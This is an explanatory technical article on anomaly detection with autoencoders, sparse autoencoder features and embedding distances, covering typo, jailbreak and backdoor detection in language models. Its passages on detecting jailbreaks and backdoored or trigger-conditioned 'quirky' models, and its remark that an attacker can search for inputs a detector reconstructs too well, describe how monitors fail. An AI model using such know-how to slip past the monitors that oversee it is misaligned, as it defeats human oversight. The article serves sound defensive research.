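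The first term may also matter less than the formula suggests. Suresh and colleagues intended the two terms to have similar scales. If the error and its median are in the same units, an embedding with the median error adds 1 to the score, but their small model's score averages 527.9 on ordinary text. Nearly all of that must come from the features, unless a few tokens have enormous errors. They give no detection results for reconstruction error alone.

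### Typos in a small model

Normal text is hard to define, so Suresh and colleagues trained a small model whose training data they knew completely. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain almost no typos. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo does not change how the rest of the word is tokenized.

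They then added one typo to each of a chosen percentage of the words, by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a nearby one on the keyboard or changing capitals. The number of different features active over a story rose almost linearly with the percentage of words with typos. When every word had a typo, the number was nearly 30% higher than for the clean story. These figures are for the sixth layer and are averaged over 50 random placements of the typos in 50 stories.

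As a detector, the energy score depended heavily on how many typos there were. With typos in 80% of words, its AUROC was 0.999, against 0.982 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.784 for the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. With typos in 20% of words, the figures were 0.815, 0.762 and 0.573. Suresh and colleagues also tried thresholds on the stories with 80% typos:

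| Threshold, in standard deviations above the normal mean | Normal samples flagged | Samples with typos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 88.6% |

The false-alarm rates are close to those of a bell curve (15.9%, 2.3% and 0.1%), so setting the threshold in standard deviations works well here. Detection would be much weaker at the lower typo rate of 20%. If the scores of normal and misspelt samples follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.815 means that a threshold of two standard deviations would catch a little under a quarter of the misspelt samples.

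The score also responds to style. It averaged 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare, compared with 568.7 on stories with typos in half their words. For a model trained only on simple stories, correctly spelt Shakespeare is further from normal than a badly misspelt story. An engineer using the score to find typos would have to treat the Shakespeare alarms as false positives.

### Typos and jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B

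Suresh and colleagues repeated the typo test on Llama with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Typos in 5% of the words cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.01%. As the typos increased, accuracy fell further and the number of active features rose. Two OpenAI models also lost accuracy, but Suresh and colleagues could not run the detector on them because OpenAI does not give access to their activations.

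The effect was smaller on MMLU-CF, a version of the benchmark designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training. There, typos in 75% of words lowered Llama's score from 53.7% to 46.3% and raised the number of active features by about 10%. Some of the drop on the original benchmark may therefore have come from questions whose exact wording Llama had memorised. Both results are averages over a whole benchmark, so they don't show whether Llama tends to fail on the questions that activate the most extra features.

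In Llama, stories with typos in 80% of words had a mean energy score of 858.9, compared with 771.8 for the same stories without typos. The two sets of scores overlapped more than in GPT-2. Suresh and colleagues attribute the greater overlap to Llama's large and varied training data, which probably contained many typos.

They also tested *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to make a model comply with requests it has learned to refuse. Another language model classified Llama's replies to 9,938 such prompts, 4,571 as complying and 5,367 as refusing. On the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated more features than unsuccessful ones. Among the 100 features most correlated with success, successful prompts activated 10.2 on average and unsuccessful ones 5.3, though some difference is inevitable because the features were selected for that correlation.

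Suresh and colleagues detected jailbreaks with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples. Its only input was the number of extra active features, not the reconstruction error. It flagged 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and 32.0% of the unsuccessful ones, and classified 67.8% of all prompts correctly. Always predicting a refusal would have been correct for 54%, so the gain is modest. Every prompt was an attempted jailbreak, so the test did not measure how often the method would flag ordinary requests.

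### The autoencoder's data and the model's data

A high energy score is a sign that a text is unusual for the language model only if the sparse autoencoder has learned what is usual for that model. This was reasonable to assume in the GPT-2 experiment, because Suresh and colleagues trained both networks on the same 650 million tokens. For Llama, they used an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations. But Llama itself had learned from a far wider range of text.

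This difference also affects the energy score, since $s$ and every $p_i$ come from the autoencoder's training data. Suppose that a feature for legal phrasing is active on one token in 1,000 in the chat logs, but on one in 20 in Llama's training text. An activation of 2 would add 13.8 to the score, compared with 5.9 if $p_i$ were the frequency in Llama's training text. A contract could then raise an alarm because people seldom paste contracts into chatbots, even if Llama was trained on many.

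How much this matters in practice is uncertain. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on text generated by the language model itself, as a stand-in for its training distribution, and compared them with autoencoders trained on other data. They measured how many features reappeared when they retrained from different random initial weights. For Pythia 2.8B, which had never learned to follow instructions, 29% of features reappeared with the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% with three instruction datasets. However, ordinary web text matched or beat the models' own text in most comparisons, probably because it is varied enough to cover what the models know. This suggests that an autoencoder for Llama should be trained on broad web text rather than chat logs, but Cho and colleagues did not test detection.

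They also counted "fake features", which are active on more than 10% of random tokens, and regarded them as defects. Such a feature would be useful for a detector if it were inactive on ordinary text.

A second difficulty is that autoencoders also make errors on ordinary text, and these errors are far from random. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the errors on about 247,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, for three models including Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the embedding could typically predict 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Some normal tokens are therefore persistently hard to reconstruct, as busy weekdays were in the factory example.

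Dividing every error by the same median, as the energy score does, doesn't correct for this. A detector could instead predict the error from the embedding, as Engels and colleagues did, and score only the error above that prediction. But the prediction might be wrong for unfamiliar embeddings, which are the ones the detector is meant to catch. Early tokens are also easier for sparse autoencoders to reconstruct, so Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage. A threshold set on long documents may therefore be too lenient for short prompts.

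The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random initial weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature autoencoder for Llama 3 8B were the same after training from different initial weights. This could undermine a score that adds up the rarity of individual features. Suresh and colleagues reply that different sets of features still span a similar space, and they got nearly identical results when they repeated the GPT-2 experiments with three other initialisations. That is good evidence for GPT-2, but for Llama they had only Goodfire's autoencoder.

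An engineer can avoid much of the mismatch by not trying to describe everything the language model has learned. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an autoencoder only on safe inputs to a model that reads both text and images. The autoencoder reconstructs a vector that summarises the activations of several layers, and the method treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. A separate threshold for each number in the vector would miss relations between layers, just as separate range checks missed the disagreement between the two thermometers. The method resembles the Siemens motor monitor, which compared each motor with its own healthy state rather than with motors in general. It also shares that monitor's drawback, because a safe request of a new kind may raise an alarm.

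### Detectors that use only the code

Several studies discard the decoder after training and look for anomalies in the code alone. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did this for image classifiers. Their method, SAID, trains a top-k sparse autoencoder at each of several layers of a frozen classifier, using ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It then stores the average code of each class. For a new image, the classifier predicts a class $c$, and SAID compares the image's code $z_l$ at layer $l$ with that class's average code $\mu_{c,l}$:

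$$s_l(x) = \frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{c,l}\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two codes. If the average code for kittens is $(3,1,0)$, an image with the code $(6,2,0)$ scores 1 and one with the code $(0,0,5)$ scores 0. The overall score is the average of these cosines over layers, and a low value indicates an out-of-distribution image. Unlike the energy score, this score does not depend on the strength of the activations.

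Karmacharya and colleagues tested semantic shift with eight other image collections, including textures, handwritten digits and chest scans of COVID patients. They used two classifiers, the transformer ViT-B/16 and the older convolutional network ResNet-50, and compared SAID with seven other detectors. The table shows the averages for SAID and three of the others. FPR95 is calculated here with normal images as the positive class.

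| Detector | ViT AUROC | ViT FPR95 | ResNet AUROC | ResNet FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 0.924 | 26.4% | 0.896 | 30.5% |
| ViM | 0.893 | 36.0% | 0.893 | 29.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.894 | 35.2% | 0.740 | 57.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.874 | 37.1% | 0.872 | 34.1% |

On average, SAID has a clear lead with the transformer, but with ResNet-50 it is about level with ViM, a detector that works on the classifier's final layer. Its scores also vary widely between datasets. With the transformer, SAID reached 0.986 on handwritten digits but only 0.726 on SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet. With ResNet-50, it reached 0.643 on SSB-Hard, while a simple score from the classifier's outputs reached 0.725. Karmacharya and colleagues report that SAID also had the best average for covariate shift, on images with changes such as blur and noise.

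Part of SAID's advantage comes from using several layers, since the competing detectors in the main comparison used only the last one. Some shifts, such as image corruption, are easier to detect in earlier layers. When Karmacharya and colleagues also gave the nearest-neighbour detector the earlier layers, it improved more than SAID did, but SAID remained better overall. The sparse code also has a practical advantage, because SAID stores one average per class and layer, while a nearest-neighbour detector has to store and search a large set of training examples.

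The most favourable recent result concerns *backdoors*, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when they appear in a prompt. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that the best single sparse feature detected backdoored behaviour with an AUROC between 0.780 and 0.868 in four models, including 0.813 in Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that used the raw activations transferred less reliably from one kind of backdoor to another. But the AUROC figures are for the best of many features, and an engineer with only normal examples would not know which feature to watch.

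Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested that harder case. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could flag when a model was using the faulty rule on hard questions with names absent from the detectors' training data.

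One detector counted the sparse features that were active on a test question but had never been active on the training questions. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.737. The Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations did about as well, at 0.741, and a method that compares the density of points around an embedding with the density around its neighbours reached 0.762. The sparse autoencoder was trained on the original Llama, not the altered versions, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Johnston and colleagues did not test the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

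Results again varied widely across tasks. On addition, counting new features gave an average AUROC of 0.998 across layers. On questions about city populations and on judging the sentiment of a text, the detectors for Llama averaged 0.494 and 0.528, close to chance, although Llama had learned the faulty rule for both. The sparse features also did not help where the raw activations failed. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the feature count and the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99.

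## Why some inputs that break the assumptions are reconstructed well

A detector based on reconstruction error misses an abnormal input whenever the autoencoder reconstructs it well. In the simplest case, point C at $(20,20)$, both thermometers read 20 degrees above their averages. C lies $20\sqrt2 \approx 28.3$ from the mean along the common direction, where the standard deviation is 2, so it is about 14 standard deviations out. The linear autoencoder replaces each reading with the average of the two, which gives $(20,20)$ again. The residual is therefore zero, lower than the squared residual of 2 for point B, where one thermometer was just 2 degrees off.

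A cleverer score does not help. Covariance weighting, for example, multiplies and adds components of the residual, and for C they are all zero.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the engineer wants to check. The relation between the thermometers still holds, because they agree. But the common temperature stayed within a few degrees of its average throughout training, so a controller trained on the same data was never trained on a pipe this hot. A range check on either thermometer would catch C, though it missed B. Range checks are much less useful for images, because an image can be far from anything in the training set even when every pixel has an ordinary brightness.

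### Perfect copies far from the data

Bouman and Heskes prove that every linear autoencoder at its optimum has points like C. Let $U$ be the matrix whose columns are the first $d$ principal directions. These have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so $U^{\top}U = I$. Principal component analysis reconstructs an input as $\hat{x} = UU^{\top}x$. Now take any list of $d$ numbers $c$ and construct the input $a = Uc$. Its reconstruction is

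$$\hat{a} = UU^{\top}Uc = Uc = a$$

so the residual is zero for every $c$.

It remains to show that $a$ can be far from all the training data. The projection $UU^{\top}x_i$ of a training example $x_i$ lies in the same subspace as $a$, so by Pythagoras

$$\lVert a - x_i\rVert^2 = \lVert x_i - UU^{\top}x_i\rVert^2 + \lVert a - UU^{\top}x_i\rVert^2 \ge \lVert a - UU^{\top}x_i\rVert^2$$

The projections of a finite training set onto the subspace lie in a bounded region, so we can put $a$ as far as we like from every training example by making $c$ long enough.

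The proof carries over to linear autoencoders because at their optimum they compute the same reconstructions as principal component analysis.

### Why ReLU networks extrapolate

Most modern networks are not linear, but many become linear beyond their training data. Their hidden units usually apply the *ReLU* function, $\max(0, z)$, which outputs zero for negative $z$ and $z$ otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network computes $\hat{x} = \Gamma x + B$ for a fixed matrix $\Gamma$ and vector $B$. As an input moves outward in a straight line, units switch only a finite number of times. After the last switch, $\Gamma$ and $B$ stay the same however far the input goes.

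A small network for the thermometers shows the effect. Its code is $h = \max(0, \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2)+10)$, and its decoder outputs $h-10$ for both readings. Ordinary temperatures keep the unit switched on, so the network averages the readings just as the linear autoencoder does. C has code 30 and is reconstructed as $(20,20)$, with a residual of zero. But $(-20,-20)$ switches the unit off and is reconstructed as $(-10,-10)$, with a squared residual of 200. This network would miss an overheated pipe and detect a frozen one. Its mirror image would do the opposite with the same training error, so the engineer cannot tell from the training error which fault the detector will miss.

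A trained network rarely continues the pattern exactly. If it copied 99% of the common temperature, it would reconstruct C as $(19.8, 19.8)$, with a squared residual of 0.08. That is twice the training average but still ordinary for a normal input.

Bouman and Heskes saw this in small ReLU networks with a one-unit code. They trained one on 100 points from a single two-dimensional cluster. One region well outside the cluster had a mean squared error below 0.1, lower than in much of the region occupied by the normal data. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder matched less well, but some errors were still too low. The regions of near-perfect reconstruction were even larger for the noisy parabola.

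Networks with sigmoid units did better. A sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, levels off at 0 and 1, so a weighted sum of sigmoids has a limited range. If that range ended at 6 degrees above average, the network would reconstruct C as $(6,6)$ at best, with a squared residual of 392. In the test with a single cluster, the area of low error ended near the outermost training points.

With two clusters, however, the sigmoid network also had an area of low error between them. No point there had a lower error than all the normal data, but a substantial area had a lower error than many normal points. As the input moves between the clusters, the output has to change from one cluster to the other, and somewhere on the way it may match the input, as with the denoising autoencoder's arrows between the arms of a spiral.

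The difference between the two kinds of unit seems to arise because a sigmoid levels off and a ReLU does not. Bouman and Heskes relate it instead to smoothness, since a sigmoid is smooth and a ReLU has a corner. But the function $\log(1+e^z)$ is also smooth, and because it is almost equal to $z$ for large $z$, a network built from it should extrapolate much as a ReLU network does. Replacing every ReLU with a sigmoid makes a deep network harder to train, because the flat parts of a sigmoid have almost no slope, which weakens the training signal as it passes back through many layers. For this reason, deep networks seldom use sigmoids throughout.

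### Searching for images that the network copies too well

Bouman and Heskes then looked for the same failure in a convolutional autoencoder, a type of network designed for images. Its code had only two numbers, and they trained it on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. They laid a grid over the plane of codes, decoded each grid point into an image, and ran that image through the whole autoencoder to measure its reconstruction loss.

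One image from outside the area that the training digits occupied had a loss of 0.014, while the lowest loss on any normal image was 8.47. It shared some features with the training digits but resembled none of them. A second network, trained on 0 and 1, had a similar spot on the border between the two classes. The image there was a mixture of a 0 and a 1 and had a loss of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for normal images.

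The gap is so wide partly because a code of two numbers loses some of the detail in every real handwritten digit, but none in an image that the decoder produced. This suggests a simple defence, which is to flag errors that are unusually low as well as those that are too high. A minimum threshold would have caught both images. But adding a little noise to such an image would raise its error into the normal range, and in the thermometer example a residual of zero is not suspicious, because A also has a residual of zero.

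Some inputs outside the training data should be reconstructed well. In the network for the digits 0 and 1, one low-loss area with few training digits contained a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which most engineers would want a detector to accept.

The failure was also easy to find with some random seeds and some choices of digits but not with others, and sometimes an area of low loss vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. An engineer who has only normal images cannot tell from the errors on those images whether a network has such areas. Bouman and Heskes therefore recommend searching for them before using a detector. A grid search is enough for a code of two numbers. For a longer code, they suggest following the gradient of the loss, but someone still has to judge whether the images it finds are abnormal. Anyone who wants to evade a detector can run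 the same kind of search.

### Copying everything

Another explanation is that the code is too wide. You et al. (2022), among others cited by Bouman and Heskes, proposed that an autoencoder can learn an "identical shortcut", passing normal and abnormal inputs through unchanged. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a narrow code prevents this. Suppose the layer before the code has $D$ numbers, the code has $d$, and one linear layer leads into the code and another out of it. To copy every input, the product of the two weight matrices must be the $D \times D$ identity matrix. This gives $D^2$ equations for $2Dd$ weights, so Cai and colleagues conclude that there is no solution if $d < D/2$. A stronger result follows from the rank of the product, which is at most $d$, so the product can't be the identity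 for any $d < D$.

Measurements on chest X-rays suggest that even networks with wide codes did not simply copy their inputs. The reconstruction error fell as the code widened to about 512 units, half of $D$, and then stopped falling. The error was still lowest on the training images, higher on new normal images and highest on abnormal ones.

A network that cannot copy every input may still copy an abnormal input that it is meant to detect. Bouman and Heskes limited the code to two numbers to prevent the network from copying everything, but it still reconstructed some abnormal inputs well. Yoon and colleagues show an autoencoder trained on MNIST that failed to copy a picture of a shirt but did copy a completely black image, fragments of digits and characters from other alphabets.

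Cai and colleagues accept this and conclude that the code should be as narrow as healthy images allow, since ideally it would carry all the information in a healthy image and none about a lesion. On one set of chest X-rays, narrowing the code from 128 units to 4 raised the AUROC from 0.605 to 0.729. On a set of brain scans, 32 units worked best (0.871) and 4 were far too few (0.708). *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods for medical images, also found width the most effective way to control the code, but pointed out that researchers still pick the best width from test results. A hospital without abnormal images could not choose the width this way.

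### Familiar parts in new combinations

An autoencoder can also reconstruct a new kind of input by combining parts it learned in training, as Rausch and colleagues' network did with most of the digits left out of its training data. Yoon and colleagues measured the effect for each MNIST digit by training on the other nine. The ordinary autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.677. With 1 as the unknown digit, the AUROC was 0.131, so the network reconstructed a random 1 better than a random example of the other nine digits about 87% of the time. The digits 4, 7 and 9 were also difficult, possibly because each can be assembled from the others. A 4 laid over a 7 looks rather like a 9.

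Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail*, describe this geometrically. Suppose a machine has two motors, and only one ran at a time in the training data. Normal inputs are then $(a,0)$ or $(0,b)$, which form two lines through the origin. A linear autoencoder that copies both lines must also copy every sum of points on them, so it copies the whole plane. If both motors run at once, giving $(1,1)$, the residual is zero. Yamaç and colleagues call this *join blindness*, after the "join", the smallest linear subspace that contains all the normal groups.

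A non-linear network can avoid the problem by mapping each input to the nearer of the two lines. It would return $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ for the abnormal input $(1,1)$, with a squared residual of 1. But training never requires this mapping, because the data never include both motors running at once. If the code is too narrow, the network may keep only what the normal groups share and so reconstruct even normal inputs poorly.

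#### Memory modules

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, try to prevent new combinations by restricting what the decoder receives. They blame two things for unwanted copies: patterns that abnormal inputs share with normal ones, such as edges, and decoders strong enough to decode abnormal codes. Their network, MemAE, stores $N$ typical codes $m_1, \dots, m_N$, which it learns during training. For a new input, it compares the code $z$ with each stored one and passes a weighted average to the decoder:

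$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,m_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z,m_j))}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two codes. MemAE then sets every weight below a small threshold to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Without this step, MemAE could still reconstruct an abnormal input well from a complicated mixture of many stored codes. When Gong and colleagues trained MemAE only on images of the digit 5 and gave it a 9, it returned a 5 of similar shape.

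The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so $\hat{z}$ cannot lie outside the range of the stored codes. If the largest stored code for the thermometers were 5, C would be reconstructed as $(5,5)$ at best. So MemAE also limits extrapolation, although it can still blend a few stored codes into a new one. In their video experiments, Gong and colleagues applied the memory to each small area of the picture separately, so a new arrangement of ordinary areas might also be reconstructed well.

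The improvements were modest. With one MNIST digit as normal, the AUROC averaged 0.975, compared with 0.962 for the same autoencoder without memory. The memory raised it from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and from 0.917 to 0.941 on a surveillance video of a footpath. It added only about 0.4 milliseconds per video frame. Its main drawback is that it makes the copies of normal inputs worse. Yoon and colleagues object that a network restricted to memorised patterns may also copy new normal inputs badly, and Bouman and Heskes describe the loss of quality as severe.

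Cai and colleagues later tested MemAE on four sets of medical images. These are the AUROCs:

| Images | Plain autoencoder, 16 units | MemAE, 16 units | Plain autoencoder, best width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (RSNA) | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | 0.564 | 0.569 | 0.613 |
| Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | 0.859 | 0.826 | 0.871 |
| Brain scans (BraTS2021) | 0.826 | 0.639 | 0.826 |

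With equal widths, MemAE was slightly better on the X-rays and worse on the brain scans, in one case much worse. The results in the last column are all better than MemAE's, but that comparison is unfair because Cai and colleagues chose those widths by their test results and left MemAE at 16 units. Even without it, the first two columns show that a memory does not reliably improve an autoencoder.

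#### Training on artificial anomalies

Yamaç and colleagues take a different approach to the same problem. They show the network artificial anomalies during training, made by adding a disturbance $e$ to a normal input $s$. The network receives $\tilde{s} = s + e$ and outputs $\hat{s}$, and training adds the following loss to the usual reconstruction error:

$$\lVert\hat{s}-s\rVert + \max\left(0,\ \alpha\lVert\tilde{s}-s\rVert - \lVert\hat{s}-\tilde{s}\rVert\right)$$

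Yamaç and colleagues also allow other measures of distance. The first term pulls the output towards the normal input, as in a denoising autoencoder. The second pushes it away from the disturbed input, by a margin that grows with the disturbance. In the motor example, adding $(0,1)$ to the normal input $(1,0)$ gives $(1,1)$, and the network learns to return $(1,0)$ instead of copying $(1,1)$.

If the output equals $s$ exactly, the first term is zero, and the second is also zero for any $\alpha$ up to 1. The push therefore does not change the ideal solution in that case, though it can still help training reach it.

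A poorly chosen disturbance can turn one normal input into another. Adding $(1,1)$ to the normal thermometer readings $(1,1)$ gives $(2,2)$, which is also normal, so the network would learn to copy a normal input badly. Disturbances can also fail to resemble the anomalies that will occur in practice. Yamaç and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only near the disturbances they sampled, so if none of those resembles C, the network may still copy C.

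They returned to Bouman and Heskes's test with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, but widened the code from 2 units to 9. In their account, an 8 lies outside the join and has a large error, whereas a 1 lies close to it and can be reconstructed well. They therefore trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, to remove combinations that the first had reconstructed well. The second cannot detect what the first has discarded, so the two detect different anomalies.

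Yamaç and colleagues report better detection on standard benchmarks and on kinds of image damage absent from training. Their theory also predicts that as the network gets better at moving abnormal inputs towards normal ones, the codes of the two become harder to tell apart, which would make any detector that compares codes less accurate.

Astrid and colleagues had earlier trained autoencoders to turn artificially disturbed inputs back into normal ones, and they also got promising benchmark results. Bouman and Heskes object that those results do not show how much of the gain came from reducing the unwanted reconstruction of inputs far from the data.

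### Simple images and small activations

Some abnormal inputs are easy to copy because they are so simple. An autoencoder for photographs has to reproduce edges, smooth surfaces and gradual changes of colour, which occur in almost any picture. Havtorn and colleagues (2021), whom Bouman and Heskes cite, attribute unwanted copies in variational autoencoders to these shared low-level features. Cottrell's 1987 network, which copied a Cadillac well, was an early example.

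Yoon and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.175 when the abnormal inputs were pictures of house numbers and 0.006 when they were uniformly grey images, which means that it reconstructed a grey image better than a normal photograph more than 99% of the time. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) uses the term *complexity bias* for such failures, in which the abnormal inputs are simpler than the training data.

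Flagging images with low reconstruction errors instead of high ones would catch nearly all the grey images, but it would miss random noise completely, because the same autoencoder had an AUROC of 1.0 on noise. Flagging both very low and very high errors would catch both, but would work less well on the house numbers, whose errors overlap more with those of normal photographs.

Yibo Zhou's *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* deals with the most extreme case. An image of all zeros passes through an autoencoder without offsets and comes out as all zeros, with no error. More generally, a ReLU network computes $\Gamma x + B$ near any given input, so

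$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert \le \lVert I-\Gamma\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert + \lVert B\rVert$$

where $\lVert I-\Gamma\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix $I-\Gamma$ can stretch a vector. When the offsets $B$ are small, a small input cannot have a large residual. This explains why an unfamiliar image with small activations can leave a small residual, the problem that Zhou's normalised distance corrects.

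Zhou gives two conditions under which the reconstruction error is a valid measure. The input's code must lie in the region that normal codes occupy, and the decoder must turn every code in that region into something normal. When both hold, the network reconstructs an abnormal input as something normal, which differs from the input. C fails the first condition because its code is far outside the normal region. The two conditions also conflict, because squeezing the normal codes into a small region makes codes outside it easy to recognise but leaves less room for the details that the decoder needs.

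Zhou's detector eases this conflict by reconstructing a classifier's activations, which contain less irrelevant detail than the image. The encoder turns the activations into class probabilities, and training pushes the probabilities for normal images towards a single class. If no class clearly dominates, that alone suggests the input is abnormal. One decoder reconstructs the activations from the class scores, and another the class scores from the probabilities. The final score combines both reconstruction errors with the highest class probability.

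Zhou built up the detector step by step, using a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 photographs. The abnormal inputs were crops from another image collection, TinyImageNet. FPR95 is the share of abnormal images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones.

| Version of the detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs the image | 42.0% | 0.892 |
| Reconstructs the activations instead | 99.5% | 0.367 |
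| Also divides the error by the length of the activation vector | 5.9% | 0.986 |
| Also compresses the code into class probabilities | 3.0% | 0.991 |
| Also scores each layer separately | 0.2% | 0.913 |
| Also adds constants that keep the score from collapsing to zero | 1.5% | 0.994 |

Dividing by the length made by far the largest difference, which supports Zhou's explanation that small activations were hiding the errors. The paper's headline result of 0.2% is inconsistent with the AUROC reported beside it, because a detector that accepts 95% of normal images and only 0.2% of abnormal ones has an AUROC of at least 0.948. The 1.5% reported in the final version is safer to use.

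The method also depends on the classifier. To make its predictions more certain, Zhou trained it without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. This lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for one type of classifier, but for another, Dense-BC, accuracy fell from 77% to 72% on CIFAR-100 and from 95% to 91% on CIFAR-10. The detector also worked less well with Dense-BC. On one set of resized scenes, it accepted 14.6% of the abnormal images, while a competing method accepted 2.4%.

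### Raising the error on whatever the network copies

The remedies so far each rely on a guess about which abnormal inputs the autoencoder will copy. Yoon and colleagues instead let the network find them. Their *normalised autoencoder* treats the squared residual as an energy and defines a probability density from it:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{T}\right)$$

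The constant $\Omega$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $T$, the temperature, controls how quickly the density falls as the error grows. An input that the network copies well has a high density, whether or not it resembles the training data. Training maximises the density of the training data, which amounts to reducing

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\lVert x'-\hat{x}'\rVert^2$$

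by gradient descent, with the samples $x'$ held fixed at each step. The first term is the usual error. The second is the error on samples from the network's own density, and training raises it. If the network copies some strange input well, that input is likely to turn up among the samples, and its error will rise. Once the samples have the same distribution as the data, the two effects cancel.

In the linear case, Yoon and colleagues show that $p$ is Gaussian and, under certain conditions, has the same covariance as the data. For the thermometers, a network with one code unit and a fitted temperature can therefore copy only 90% of the common deviation, while still discarding all of the disagreement. The network reconstructs C as $(18,18)$, with a squared residual of 8. Normal inputs average 0.08, of which 0.04 comes from the missing 10%, so C scores a hundred times the normal average. Copying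 less of the common deviation makes the network less accurate on normal inputs, but it also makes the error rise with distance.

Drawing the samples is the hard part. The usual method takes many small steps towards lower error and adds random noise to each. If it starts at the training data and takes only a few steps, it never reaches places like C. Yoon and colleagues start from images that the decoder produces, since inputs with a low error tend to lie close to such images. With one MNIST digit held out, this gave an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.679 when starting from the training data and 0.677 for the ordinary autoencoder. For the digit 1, the AUROC rose from 0.131 to 0.919. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it reached 0.920 on house numbers and 0.963 on grey images.

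This method gives the largest gains of any remedy, but it takes a lot of computation and is delicate to train. Every training step needs new samples, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the network needed pretraining as an ordinary autoencoder to get decent results. Yoon and colleagues also added a penalty to stop the error on the samples from growing without limit. They used abnormal images from a separate collection to choose their settings, and an engineer with only normal data would have to find or create such images.

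The CMS Collaboration later tried the normalised autoencoder on simulated particle collisions. The normal data were jets (sprays of particles) produced by known processes, and the abnormal inputs were jets in which some of the particles would be invisible dark matter. An ordinary autoencoder failed because it also reconstructed the abnormal jets well. The collaboration reports that the normalised version is numerically unstable, needs ad hoc penalties, and can still reconstruct abnormal inputs well. One weakness is that the loss compares only the average error on the samples with the average error on the data, and these can be equal even when the samples lie in a completely different region from the data.

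The collaboration's own version therefore minimises the *Wasserstein distance* between the samples and the training data. This is the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. If the data are 0 and 2 and the samples are 5 and 7, the distance is 5, whatever the reconstruction errors at those points. The collaboration reports stable training and better detection than with the normalised autoencoder for a wide range of hypothetical particles. Sampling happens only during training, so the finished detector needs no more computation than an ordinary autoencoder. But the sampler can take only a limited number of steps, and if it never reaches a region that the network reconstructs well, the error there may stay low.

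## What embedding-distance detectors measure that reconstruction error does not

Point C, where both thermometers read 20 degrees above average, leaves no residual, but its code is 20, while the codes of normal inputs stay within a few units of zero. A score computed from the residual does not reflect that difference. Embedding-distance detectors use only an input's position in a network's internal representation, without reconstructing the input.

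### Distance to the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned the Mahalanobis distance into a detector for any trained classifier. An engineer runs the training examples through the classifier, records each embedding $\phi(x)$ at the last layer before the output, and averages the embeddings of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. The deviations from these means, taken over all classes together, give one covariance matrix:

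$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\ \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $y_i$ is the class of example $i$. For a new input, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

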